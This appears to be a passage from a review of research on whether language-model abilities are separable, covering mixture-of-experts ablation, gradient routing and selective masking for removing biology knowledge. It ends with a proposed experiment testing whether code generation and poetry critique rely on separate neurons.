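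There are also signs of a shared core. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active together regardless of the domain.

These results show which experts a model uses, but not whether it needs them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* by removing experts from Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They used routing to pick a group of 16 experts for each of six languages and capabilities, and wrote down what they expected each group to do before removing any. To remove a group, they set its router scores to minus infinity, so other experts took its place. The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, on the intended kind of text and on the worst-affected other kind. They compared languages only with languages and capabilities only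 with capabilities.

| Experts removed | Loss on intended text | Largest loss on other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) | 4.2 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) | 1.7 |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.08 (general) | 4.6 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (maths) | 2.9 |

(The sixth group, for general reasoning, did no more damage than random experts.)

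Salomone and colleagues counted a group as a module only if the ratio was at least 3 and the damage exceeded that from random experts. Only Arabic passed after they allowed for sampling error. They conclude that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves" under careful testing, but this conclusion is too strong for code, which missed the basic threshold by 0.009 nats. The figures fit partial separation better than no separation.

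More worryingly, the result depends on the measure. Removing the maths experts appeared to harm mainly maths when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, its accuracy fell by 16 points on maths (four of 25 problems) and by 11 points on a general exam. Removing the code experts made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but had no measurable effect on how many of 60 problems it solved. The experts that process code may not be the ones that matter most for writing it, although a test this small could easily miss a moderate loss.

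The experiment also left the shared expert and all the attention heads in place, so it can't show how much the capabilities overlap in those components. The researchers used Qwen3 to check that their method detects modularity, but they report only that languages and tasks use different experts in it. This confirms that their way of finding groups works, but not that their removal test does.

### Sending whole documents to the same experts

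Wang and colleagues trained a model, EMO, to group its experts by subject without subject labels. For each document, they averaged the router's weights over all the tokens, kept the d experts with the highest averages, and restricted every token to this pool. They picked d at random for each document so the model would work with pools of different sizes. They balanced the load across experts over many documents at once.

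The EMO paper compares EMO with a standard model that had the same architecture and training text. For each subject area in the MMLU exam, the researchers kept the experts that the router used most and discarded the rest. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. Keeping an eighth lowered accuracy by about 3 and 15 points, respectively. More elaborate ways of choosing experts did not prevent the standard model's large losses, so the difference probably came from the models rather than from how the experts were chosen.

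EMO's groups of tokens also corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films, music, television and books. The group for reviews is probably the closest that any of these models has to one for poetry critique.

The full EMO performed slightly worse than the standard model overall. It scored higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) but lower on tasks that require written answers (57.9% against 59.7%) and on GSM8K (12.0% against 13.9%).

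These results show that a small set of experts, together with the attention heads and the shared expert, is nearly sufficient for a subject. They don't show that the set is necessary, or that other subjects can do without it. Two subjects might each work with a quarter of the experts and have most of those experts in common.

### Experts trained on separate data

Developers can also assign experts to subjects directly. DEMix, an early design, trains each expert on only one domain, and removing an expert approximates a model that was never trained on that domain. But DEMix has no shared feed-forward block, so an expert for a rare subject has to learn basic language from very little text. *FlexOlmo* (2025) avoids this by starting every expert from a model already trained on a trillion tokens of public text, so all the experts inherit what that model learned. Each dataset owner then trains an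 expert on 50 billion tokens of its own private data and contributes it to a merged model.

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned experts to kinds of thinking instead of subjects. They copied every layer of a small pretrained model four times, to serve as experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers in which another model had labelled each sentence with one of the four kinds. They then trained the router on the same answers, and finally trained everything together on 939,000 unlabelled examples. The experts stayed largely specialised after this last stage.

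Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two maths benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert lowered performance on every benchmark. The model therefore has something like a shared core with specialised parts, although its designers gave the four experts equal status. The router also used the language expert mostly in the early layers, although nothing in the training required this. Han and colleagues found a similar order in ordinary models, where only the neurons for language appeared in the early layers.

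This model allows a rare check of the localisers borrowed from brain imaging, because the researchers knew roughly where the specialised parts should be. The localiser that compares hard problems with easy ones correctly picked out the logic expert. The language localiser picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The localiser for thinking about minds mostly missed the social expert, even though the router sent social text to it.

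The failure may be due to the test materials, since that localiser used only 10 pairs of stories, far fewer examples than the language localiser. Whatever the reason, the localiser missed a social expert that developers had deliberately trained, so its failure to find social units in ordinary models is weak evidence that none exist.

### Confining what a model learns

*Gradient routing* separates abilities inside a model without a router. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) changed only the backward pass of training, which computes the gradients used to update the weights. They multiplied the gradients by a mask that depended on the data, where 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. The whole network can then help predict a sentence about viruses while only a chosen region learns from it.

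The researchers applied this method to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed learning on 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage wasn't selective at first. It became selective only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on web text and then on two of the biology papers, which left the loss 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

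Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, *selective gradient masking*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The training treated three groups of articles differently:

| Articles | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
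| Biology | Normal | Only the biology weights |
| A random 10% of the rest | Biology weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| The remaining 90% | Normal | All weights |

Training on the articles in the middle row makes the model able to work without its biology weights. After training, the researchers permanently set those weights to zero.

### Mislabelled text and retraining

In the last row of the table, mislabelled biology articles update the whole network, but little biology leaks into the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leakage by training small models on English and Spanish stories and then removing the Spanish ability. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage also fell as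 the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Cloud and colleagues call the likely explanation *absorption*. Once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish from labelled text, they also help predict unlabelled Spanish, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. English and Spanish are easy to separate because they have few words in common.

To test whether the removal was superficial, Shilov and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other articles. It took 350 steps to predict biology as well as an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. An ordinary model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, took only 50. Selective masking therefore seems to keep most biological knowledge out of the remaining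 weights, whereas RMU mainly makes it hard to use.

### What the separation costs

Shilov and colleagues expressed the penalties in terms of training compute. A penalty of 38% means that the model predicts a given kind of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute.

| Training | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking, after removal | 99% | 38% | 5% |
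| No biology articles | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| No biology or related articles | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the same compute. Selective masking reduced general knowledge only a little, but it considerably reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which presumably share facts and vocabulary with biology.

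A less obvious drawback is that the model was already bad at biology before the removal, with a penalty of 85%. Biology articles could update so few weights that the model never learned the subject well. Much of the biology deficit in the table therefore existed before the removal, and comparing the model before and after would show a much smaller effect. A looser version of the method reduced the penalty before removal to 30%, but it also removed less, leaving a penalty of 88% afterwards. The method therefore requires a compromise between making both abilities strong and making them easy to separate.

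*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a better way to keep abilities apart. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each special subject to a large core that is always on. Training on a special subject always updates that subject's module but updates the core only some of the time. The researchers tested GRAM on children's stories with four special topics. The model did nearly as well as an ordinary one on any topic whose module was on. With the module for alien encounters on, it predicted stories on that topic as well as the ordinary model had after 99% of its training. With the module for deadlines off, it predicted deadline stories only as well as the ordinary model had after 61%. The pattern held whichever module the researchers switched on, which makes it a double dissociation.

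The 61% also reflects how much the topics share. A model trained without any deadline stories scored 65% on them, so most of what a model needs to predict these stories can be learned from other stories. A module contains only what is specific to its topic. The gap between models trained on filtered text and ordinary models widened when the models were larger and trained on more text, perhaps because small models mostly learn general features of language.

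Roland and colleagues got similar results with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The core had learned other programming languages, so the Lisp experiment tested whether Lisp can be separated from other code, not whether code can be separated from prose. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

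### Are these models more separable than ordinary ones?

Judged by the immediate rise in loss, models with built-in separation are not clearly more selective than ordinary ones:

| Model and parts removed | Loss on target | Loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, language and code neurons | 3.37 | 0.01 |
| Command A+, Arabic experts | 1.80 | 0.43 |
| Command A+, code experts | 0.49 | 0.17 |
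| Gradient routing, virology neurons | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| The same, after repair and retraining | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The figures for Mistral-7B come from Armstrong and colleagues, who subtracted the damage from random neurons. Those for Command A+ are the largest losses on other text, not averages. The comparison is also unfair to gradient routing, because virology, unlike Chinese, shares most of its vocabulary with other English text. Selective masking offers resistance to retraining, which few studies of ordinary models have measured.

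Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, made a much fairer comparison. They trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia text, using selective masking for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They left the biology weights in place and applied three standard removal methods that did not use any information about how the models had been trained. For the same loss of biology knowledge, two of the methods did about four times as much damage to other subjects in the ordinary model (0% masking) as in the most separated models, and the third did 1.3 times as much.

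The researchers also used the six models to test three measures of separation, each comparing a model's final activations on biology articles with those on other articles. All three showed more separation as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Measures based on activations can therefore detect this kind of separation, at least when it is large. But the three measures also showed somewhat more separation between biology's neighbouring subjects and everything else, which the training had not tried to separate, so a small change would be weak evidence that the training had separated its intended subject.

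Abilities are harder to separate after ordinary pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving a pretrained model's biology knowledge into removable experts. With gradient masking alone, the model still answered 68.4% of hazardous biology questions correctly after those experts were removed, because masking only controls where new learning goes. Two more techniques lowered this to 64.3%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing, and removing more of the knowledge requires a further clean-up step.

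Models with built-in separation show that some of the overlap between abilities in ordinary models comes from how developers train them rather than from the abilities themselves. They don't show that ordinary training separates abilities to the same degree. In the two experiments that trained matched models with and without built-in separation, ordinary training produced less separation.

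## Designing a test for code generation and poetry critique

None of the ablation studies above tests literary judgement. Bair and colleagues came closest when they searched for heads that matter for rhyming and for code, but a model can rhyme well and still be useless as a critic. Finding out whether code generation and poetry critique are separate would need a new experiment, although most of the methods already exist.

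Testing only those two abilities would leave the result ambiguous, because they differ both in material (code or verse) and in operation (writing or criticising). If ablation separated them, the model might have different machinery for code and poetry, or different machinery for writing things and finding fault with them. Adding two more tasks makes it possible to tell:

| | Write | Criticise |
|---|---|---|
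| Code | Write a function that fits a description | Find the bug in a program |
| Poetry | Write a poem that fits a brief | Find the flaw in a poem |

### Scoring the four tasks

Writing code is the easiest of the four to score, since a function either passes a set of hidden tests or fails them.

To test how well a model criticises code, researchers can plant one bug in a working program, such as "<" where the program needs "<=". The model has to identify the faulty line and explain what is wrong with it. In a separate prompt, it is given the working version, and it gets credit only if it doesn't report the same bug there. Otherwise, a model that flagged every comparison as wrong would score well.

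The same method works for poetry critique. Researchers take a competent poem and plant one flaw in it. Some flaws are almost mechanical, such as a broken rhyme or a line with an extra beat. Others take judgement to spot, such as a metaphor that clashes with the one before it, or a last line that explains what the poem has already made clear. The two kinds need separate scores, because a model could detect every broken rhyme without being able to detect the flaws that take judgement. Experienced readers should compare the two versions without knowing which is the original, and researchers should keep only the poems where the readers clearly prefer the original. The poems should also be new or obscure, since a model might detect a changed word in a famous sonnet only because it has memorised the text.

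A grader with a list of the planted flaws only has to check whether a critique names the right one. This is much easier than judging the critique's overall quality, but it doesn't test whether the model can recognise what is good in a poem. The experiment therefore needs a second dataset, such as pairs of poems that a panel of readers has ranked.

Writing poems is the hardest task to score. A program can check line count, syllables and rhymes, but not whether the poem is good. To judge quality, readers can compare each poem with one that the intact model wrote to the same brief, again without knowing which is which. If the damaged model still writes as well as before, readers should prefer its poems about half the time.

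### Running the experiment

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide a good template. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task they chose the important units on 1,000 examples, removed them, and scored the model on 200 other examples of every task. For code and poetry, the steps would be:

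1. Collect two sets of items for each task from different sources: 1,000 for choosing neurons and 400 for testing.
2. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron affects the model's preference for a right answer over a wrong one. For critique, this could be a critique that names the planted flaw against one that names a flaw the poem doesn't have.
3. Rank the neurons by their effect on that task alone, not by how much *more* they matter for it than for other tasks, so that shared neurons stay on the list.
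4. Remove the top 0.1% for one task, score the model on all four test sets, and restore it. Do the same for the other three tasks.
5. Remove the same number of random neurons from the same layers, and repeat this with at least 20 random sets.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of neurons.

The controls for similar wording and for untrained networks apply here too. Planting flaws in a text helps with both, because the original and flawed versions share nearly all their words.

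Li and Subramani's results are a good reason to use neurons instead of larger units. When they removed whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own units lowered its score by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's units. With a different ranking method, the gap was 5.4 points. With single neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

However, the neurons that mattered varied a lot between examples. Neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of those that mattered in any one example. A short list of "code neurons" may therefore leave out most of what the model uses to write a particular program. The two ranking methods also chose very different neurons for the same task (average Jaccard index 0.16), so it would be worth running the whole experiment with both.

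Li and Subramani also removed the heads and blocks that two tasks shared, and then those that only one task used. Removing the shared units did the most damage in every task except addition. Removing the units that only addition used eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, but also 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Making the same comparison for code and poetry would show how much of the damage comes from losing units that both tasks use.

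### What each hypothesis predicts

The next table shows the matrix each hypothesis predicts. The figures are invented. Each is the percentage of above-chance performance lost, minus the average loss from removing random neurons.

| Hypothesis | Neurons removed | Write code | Criticise code | Write poems | Criticise poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate by material | Write code | 60 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
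| | Criticise code | 42 | 56 | 2 | 4 |
| | Write poems | 3 | 2 | 58 | 43 |
| | Criticise poems | 2 | 4 | 41 | 55 |
| Separate by operation | Write code | 60 | 3 | 43 | 2 |
| | Criticise code | 4 | 56 | 2 | 42 |
| | Write poems | 44 | 2 | 58 | 3 |
| | Criticise poems | 2 | 41 | 4 | 55 |
| Four separate abilities | Write code | 60 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| | Criticise code | 5 | 56 | 2 | 4 |
| | Write poems | 3 | 2 | 58 | 5 |
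| | Criticise poems | 2 | 4 | 4 | 55 |
| One shared substrate | Write code | 56 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| | Criticise code | 53 | 54 | 49 | 52 |
| | Write poems | 51 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| | Criticise poems | 50 | 52 | 52 | 54 |

If each ability depends on so many neurons that no small set matters much, every entry will be close to zero.

A real result would probably be a mixture, perhaps like this one (also invented):

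| Neurons removed | Write code | Criticise code | Write poems | Criticise poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | 62 | 38 | 14 | 10 |
| Criticise code | 35 | 55 | 9 | 24 |
| Write poems | 12 | 8 | 58 | 36 |
| Criticise poems | 9 | 22 | 33 | 51 |

Averaging the cells by what the two tasks have in common makes the matrix easier to read:

| What the two tasks share | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both (the same task) | 56.5 |
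| Material only | 35.5 |
| Operation only | 18 |
| Neither | 9 |

Damaging the components that one task relies on still lowers scores by 9% on tasks that share neither its material nor its operation, which suggests a small common core. Sharing the material adds 26.5 points to that loss and sharing the operation adds 9, so this model would be organised mainly by material. The remaining 12 points of the average same-task loss are specific to the combination of material and operation. This arithmetic assumes that the effects of different kinds of damage add up, which is only roughly true, especially when a score is already near its minimum.

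The example also shows why the experiment needs all four tasks. With only code generation and poetry critique, the matrix would have had losses of 62 and 51 on the diagonal and 10 and 9 off it. That pattern looks like a clean double dissociation, but it can't show that the material mattered about three times as much as the operation.

### Chance levels and sampling error

The losses have to be shares of above-chance performance because raw points can be very misleading. Suppose that a removal lowers a model's score from 75% to 65% on a test of poetry critique with two options, and from 60% to 54% on a test of writing code. The losses of 10 and 6 points look similar. But a model that guessed would score 50% on the critique test and practically 0% on the code test. The share lost is

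(score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

which is 10/25, or 40%, for critique and 6/60, or 10%, for code.

This correction can reverse a conclusion. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small models and measured six abilities. One intact Llama model scored 32% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%. It kept 76% of that score after losing layers, which made its knowledge seem fairly robust. After the correction, the figure was −5%, which means that the model was guessing. The order in which the abilities failed also looked less consistent across the models, with agreement falling from 0.92 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

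In the written tests of critique, a model that chose a line of a sonnet at random would find the flawed one about 7% of the time.

Small samples are another source of error. If a model answers a fraction p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 400 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or about 2.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of items has a standard error of 3.2 points.

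Using the same 400 items before and after the removal is better, because only the items whose result changes add to the standard error. If 40 items go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, the loss is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points.

Correcting for chance magnifies these errors. A standard error of 2.2 points is 9% of above-chance performance when the score is 75% and chance is 50%, while an error of 2.4 points is 4% when the score is 60% and chance is 0%. Two-option tests therefore need more items. Even if none of the removals had an effect, about one of the 16 cells would fall outside its 95% interval by luck.

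### What to put in place of a removed neuron

A later layer always receives some value from each neuron, so "removing" a neuron means replacing its value with another. Researchers usually choose zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It can take away information that the model needed (*deletion*) or add false or contradictory information (*spoofing*), and only the damage from deletion shows how much the neuron mattered.

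To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact model's output on input x and M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the average activation, 18% as much as an activation from another input, and only 11% as much as zero. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component was therefore spoofing. The method is less convenient for a damage matrix, because the best constant depends on the task and each cell needs its own search.

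Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula that shows how spoofing can happen. They place every replacement value v on a single scale:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

The neuron has one activation on the current text and another on its partner, such as the flawed version of a good poem. Here m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes any sign of which version the model is reading, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it would have on the partner.

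For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 4 on sound poems and 2 on flawed ones. When the model reads a sound poem, m is 3 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which signals a flaw much more strongly than any real flaw does. When the model reads a flawed poem, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 3, which exaggerates the correct signal. The damaged model might then call every poem flawed. Its accuracy would rise on the flawed versions and fall sharply on the sound ones, which is another reason to score both.

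The choice of replacement affects tests of whether components are sufficient far more than tests of whether they are necessary. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares all three replacements and finds that they agree to within seven points when researchers remove the chosen components. When researchers keep only those components and replace everything else, the model keeps its original prediction 33% of the time with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with activations from other inputs. Zeros do best partly because they also remove components that worked against the answer. The choice also matters in removal tests, as Li and Janson's figures for single components show.

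Replacing attention heads' outputs with averages can also hide a difference between groups of heads. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), doing this to either of two groups lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the groups looked alike. The paper instead uses zeros as a deliberately aggressive test, and claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal. That is reasonable, but a researcher who tries several replacements and keeps the one that best separates the groups will find separation too easily.

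A sensible plan for code and poetry is to choose the average as the main replacement before seeing any results, then repeat the experiment with the other two replacements. Li and Subramani similarly used zeros first and then averages, and reached the same conclusions with both. The average should come from an even mix of all four tasks. An average taken only from programs would pass a signal of code to later layers, which could disrupt the model's processing of a poem.

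### Parts that seem to take over

Removing a component can do less damage because other components seem to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same thing across model sizes and families, though the repair is usually incomplete. If other components compensated more for poetry critique than for code generation, the test would understate how much poetry critique normally depends on the removed neurons.

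Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on when a neuron is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. When a researcher removes the first neuron, the later one has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. The later neuron is behaving as it always does, even though the model appears to have repaired 4 points of the damage.

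Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers gradually weakened the signal from these neurons and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions. In 68 of them, the response changed steadily in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. This is good evidence for that task, because a backup that switched on only after the damage would have produced a sudden change. But the researchers chose these directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion that oppose the signal may be much lower elsewhere. They also tested only single-word answers, so writing a program may work differently.

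Whichever explanation is right, a small drop in performance doesn't prove that a removed neuron was doing nothing. Removing neurons in groups helps. So does recalculating the ranking after each small removal, as Pochinkov and Schoots did for this reason. Researchers can also remove two groups separately and then together. If removing both lowers performance by much more than the sum of the separate drops, each group was probably compensating for the other's removal.

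### Answer formats and fragile tasks

Two tasks can appear to share machinery because they ask for the same kind of answer. In a small Llama model, Bair and colleagues found an attention head whose removal reduced scores on biology and a general exam to the level of guessing, apparently because both used lettered options. In the four-task experiment, both kinds of criticism ask the model to quote a line and explain what is wrong with it. If removing the neurons for one harmed the other, the cause might be that both tasks require quoting, rather than that both require criticism.

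If the criticism tasks are multiple choice and the writing tasks require long answers, writing and criticising could look separate even if they use the same neurons. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and retrained it. The model regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required written solutions.

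It is best to give every task two versions, one in which the model writes its answer and one in which it doesn't. For criticism, the model can choose the better of two programs or poems. For writing, researchers can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a good program or poem than to a copy that has been made worse. A separation between writing and criticism is believable only if it appears in both versions, and if neurons selected using one version also affect performance on the other.

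Code may also be more fragile than critique. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models, some removals sharply reduced scores on mathematics and code, while summarisation stayed mostly stable. One missing bracket makes a whole program fail, but a critique can still identify the right flaw despite a grammatical slip. Removing one layer from a Qwen model caused many more unbalanced parentheses.

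The researchers handled this problem well for arithmetic. They asked for the answers to 200 simple sums and checked only the first token, so the model didn't have to write anything longer. Accuracy still fell sharply after some removals, which shows that they had damaged arithmetic itself. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to correct and corrupted programs would do the same for code.

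Testing a model with increasing fractions of its neurons removed shows when it starts to break down generally. Siam and colleagues removed between 5% and 35% of the neurons in two code models, starting with those *least* selective for code. The larger model's score on HumanEval fell from 85% to 66% with 20% removed and to 43% with 35% removed. With 20% removed, 18% of the smaller model's answers got stuck in a loop or failed to end, and with 35% removed, 92% did. At that point a low score is very weak evidence about programming ability. A difference between the effects on code generation and poetry critique is much better evidence that they are separable if it appears at small fractions, before answers start to degenerate.

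### Retraining as a second test

A damaged model may be unable to use an ability even though it still has most of what the ability requires. Retraining can help reveal this. If poetry critique returns after retraining on a few dozen examples, the removal probably blocked access to the ability without removing its basis, since a few dozen examples are too few to teach it from scratch.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the half of its neurons that responded most selectively to place names. Its score on all names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, and two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Because the model had needed only three passes to learn the task originally, this recovery shows that the remaining neurons could learn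 the task, but not that they had kept much of it.

Their results for DistilGPT2, another small model, show why random controls matter. Removing the chosen neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Whatever the chosen neurons responded to, the score depended less on them than on random ones. After retraining, the model scored 0.507, higher than before the removal, so some of the apparent recovery came from further training.

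Retraining can restore a damaged model's abilities at very different speeds. After Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the 16 layers in a Llama model, it could no longer *call functions*, which means asking another program to do something in a fixed format. It kept only 7% of its mathematics score. Retraining on a million tokens covering both abilities and several others restored function calling to 88% of its original score and mathematics to 38%. With 4.5 million tokens, mathematics reached 58%. The damaged model had produced a readable function call for only 6% of the prompts, so much of the fast recovery probably came from relearning the format.

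Siam and colleagues' results from pruning two code models suggest the same division, because retraining easily repaired most of the broken output but did not restore a good part of the programming ability. They removed 35% of the smaller model's neurons, then retrained it on about 7,000 programming examples. The share of answers that looped or failed to end fell from 92% to 1.5%, but the model's HumanEval score rose only from 7% to 31%, about half of its original 63%. The larger model's score rose from 43% to 68%, compared with 85% before pruning.

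A slow recovery doesn't prove that a removal was specific, though. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights of their pruned Llama model on school mathematics problems, and its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original 79.3%. But they had removed a quarter of the layers without targeting mathematics, so the smaller model may have had less capacity for any difficult skill.

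After removing the neurons for code generation or poetry critique, researchers could retrain each model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of the task it lost. They should also retrain a control model with random neurons removed until it scores equally low. If the model without critique neurons recovers at least as fast as the control, those neurons held little that was special to critique. Researchers should also retrain another copy of the model without critique neurons on ordinary prose alone. If its critiques improve too, the removal probably damaged writing in general.

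None of these models shows how long it takes to learn critique from scratch. The ideal comparison is a model trained without any criticism, much as Shilov and colleagues used one trained without biology articles. Training a large model this way would be very expensive.

### Locating an ability and changing it

Research on facts suggests that even if removing a set of neurons destroys poetry critique, training those neurons may not be the best way to improve it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues that Li and Subramani cite, found that the place where a causal test locates a fact does not predict where editing the model works best. Researchers can often change a fact by editing a layer that the test did not pick out.

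Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another layer wrote. Li and Subramani also found that the same feed-forward blocks mattered for nearly all of their tasks, which suggests that editing one of those blocks can easily affect other abilities. They note that editing methods often change more than intended.

Later experiments on skills suggest the same conclusion. Neither the targeted fine-tuning by Bhandari and colleagues nor the hand edit by Bushnaq and colleagues clearly outperformed a less targeted alternative.

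Researchers could test this in the four-task experiment by training three copies of the intact model on poetry critique. They would update only the critique neurons in the first copy, an equal number of random neurons from the same layers in the second, and all the weights in the third, then score each copy on all four tasks. If the first copy improved no more than the second, the damage matrix would be a poor guide to which neurons to train for critique, even though it would still be a good guide to which ones the model needs for it.
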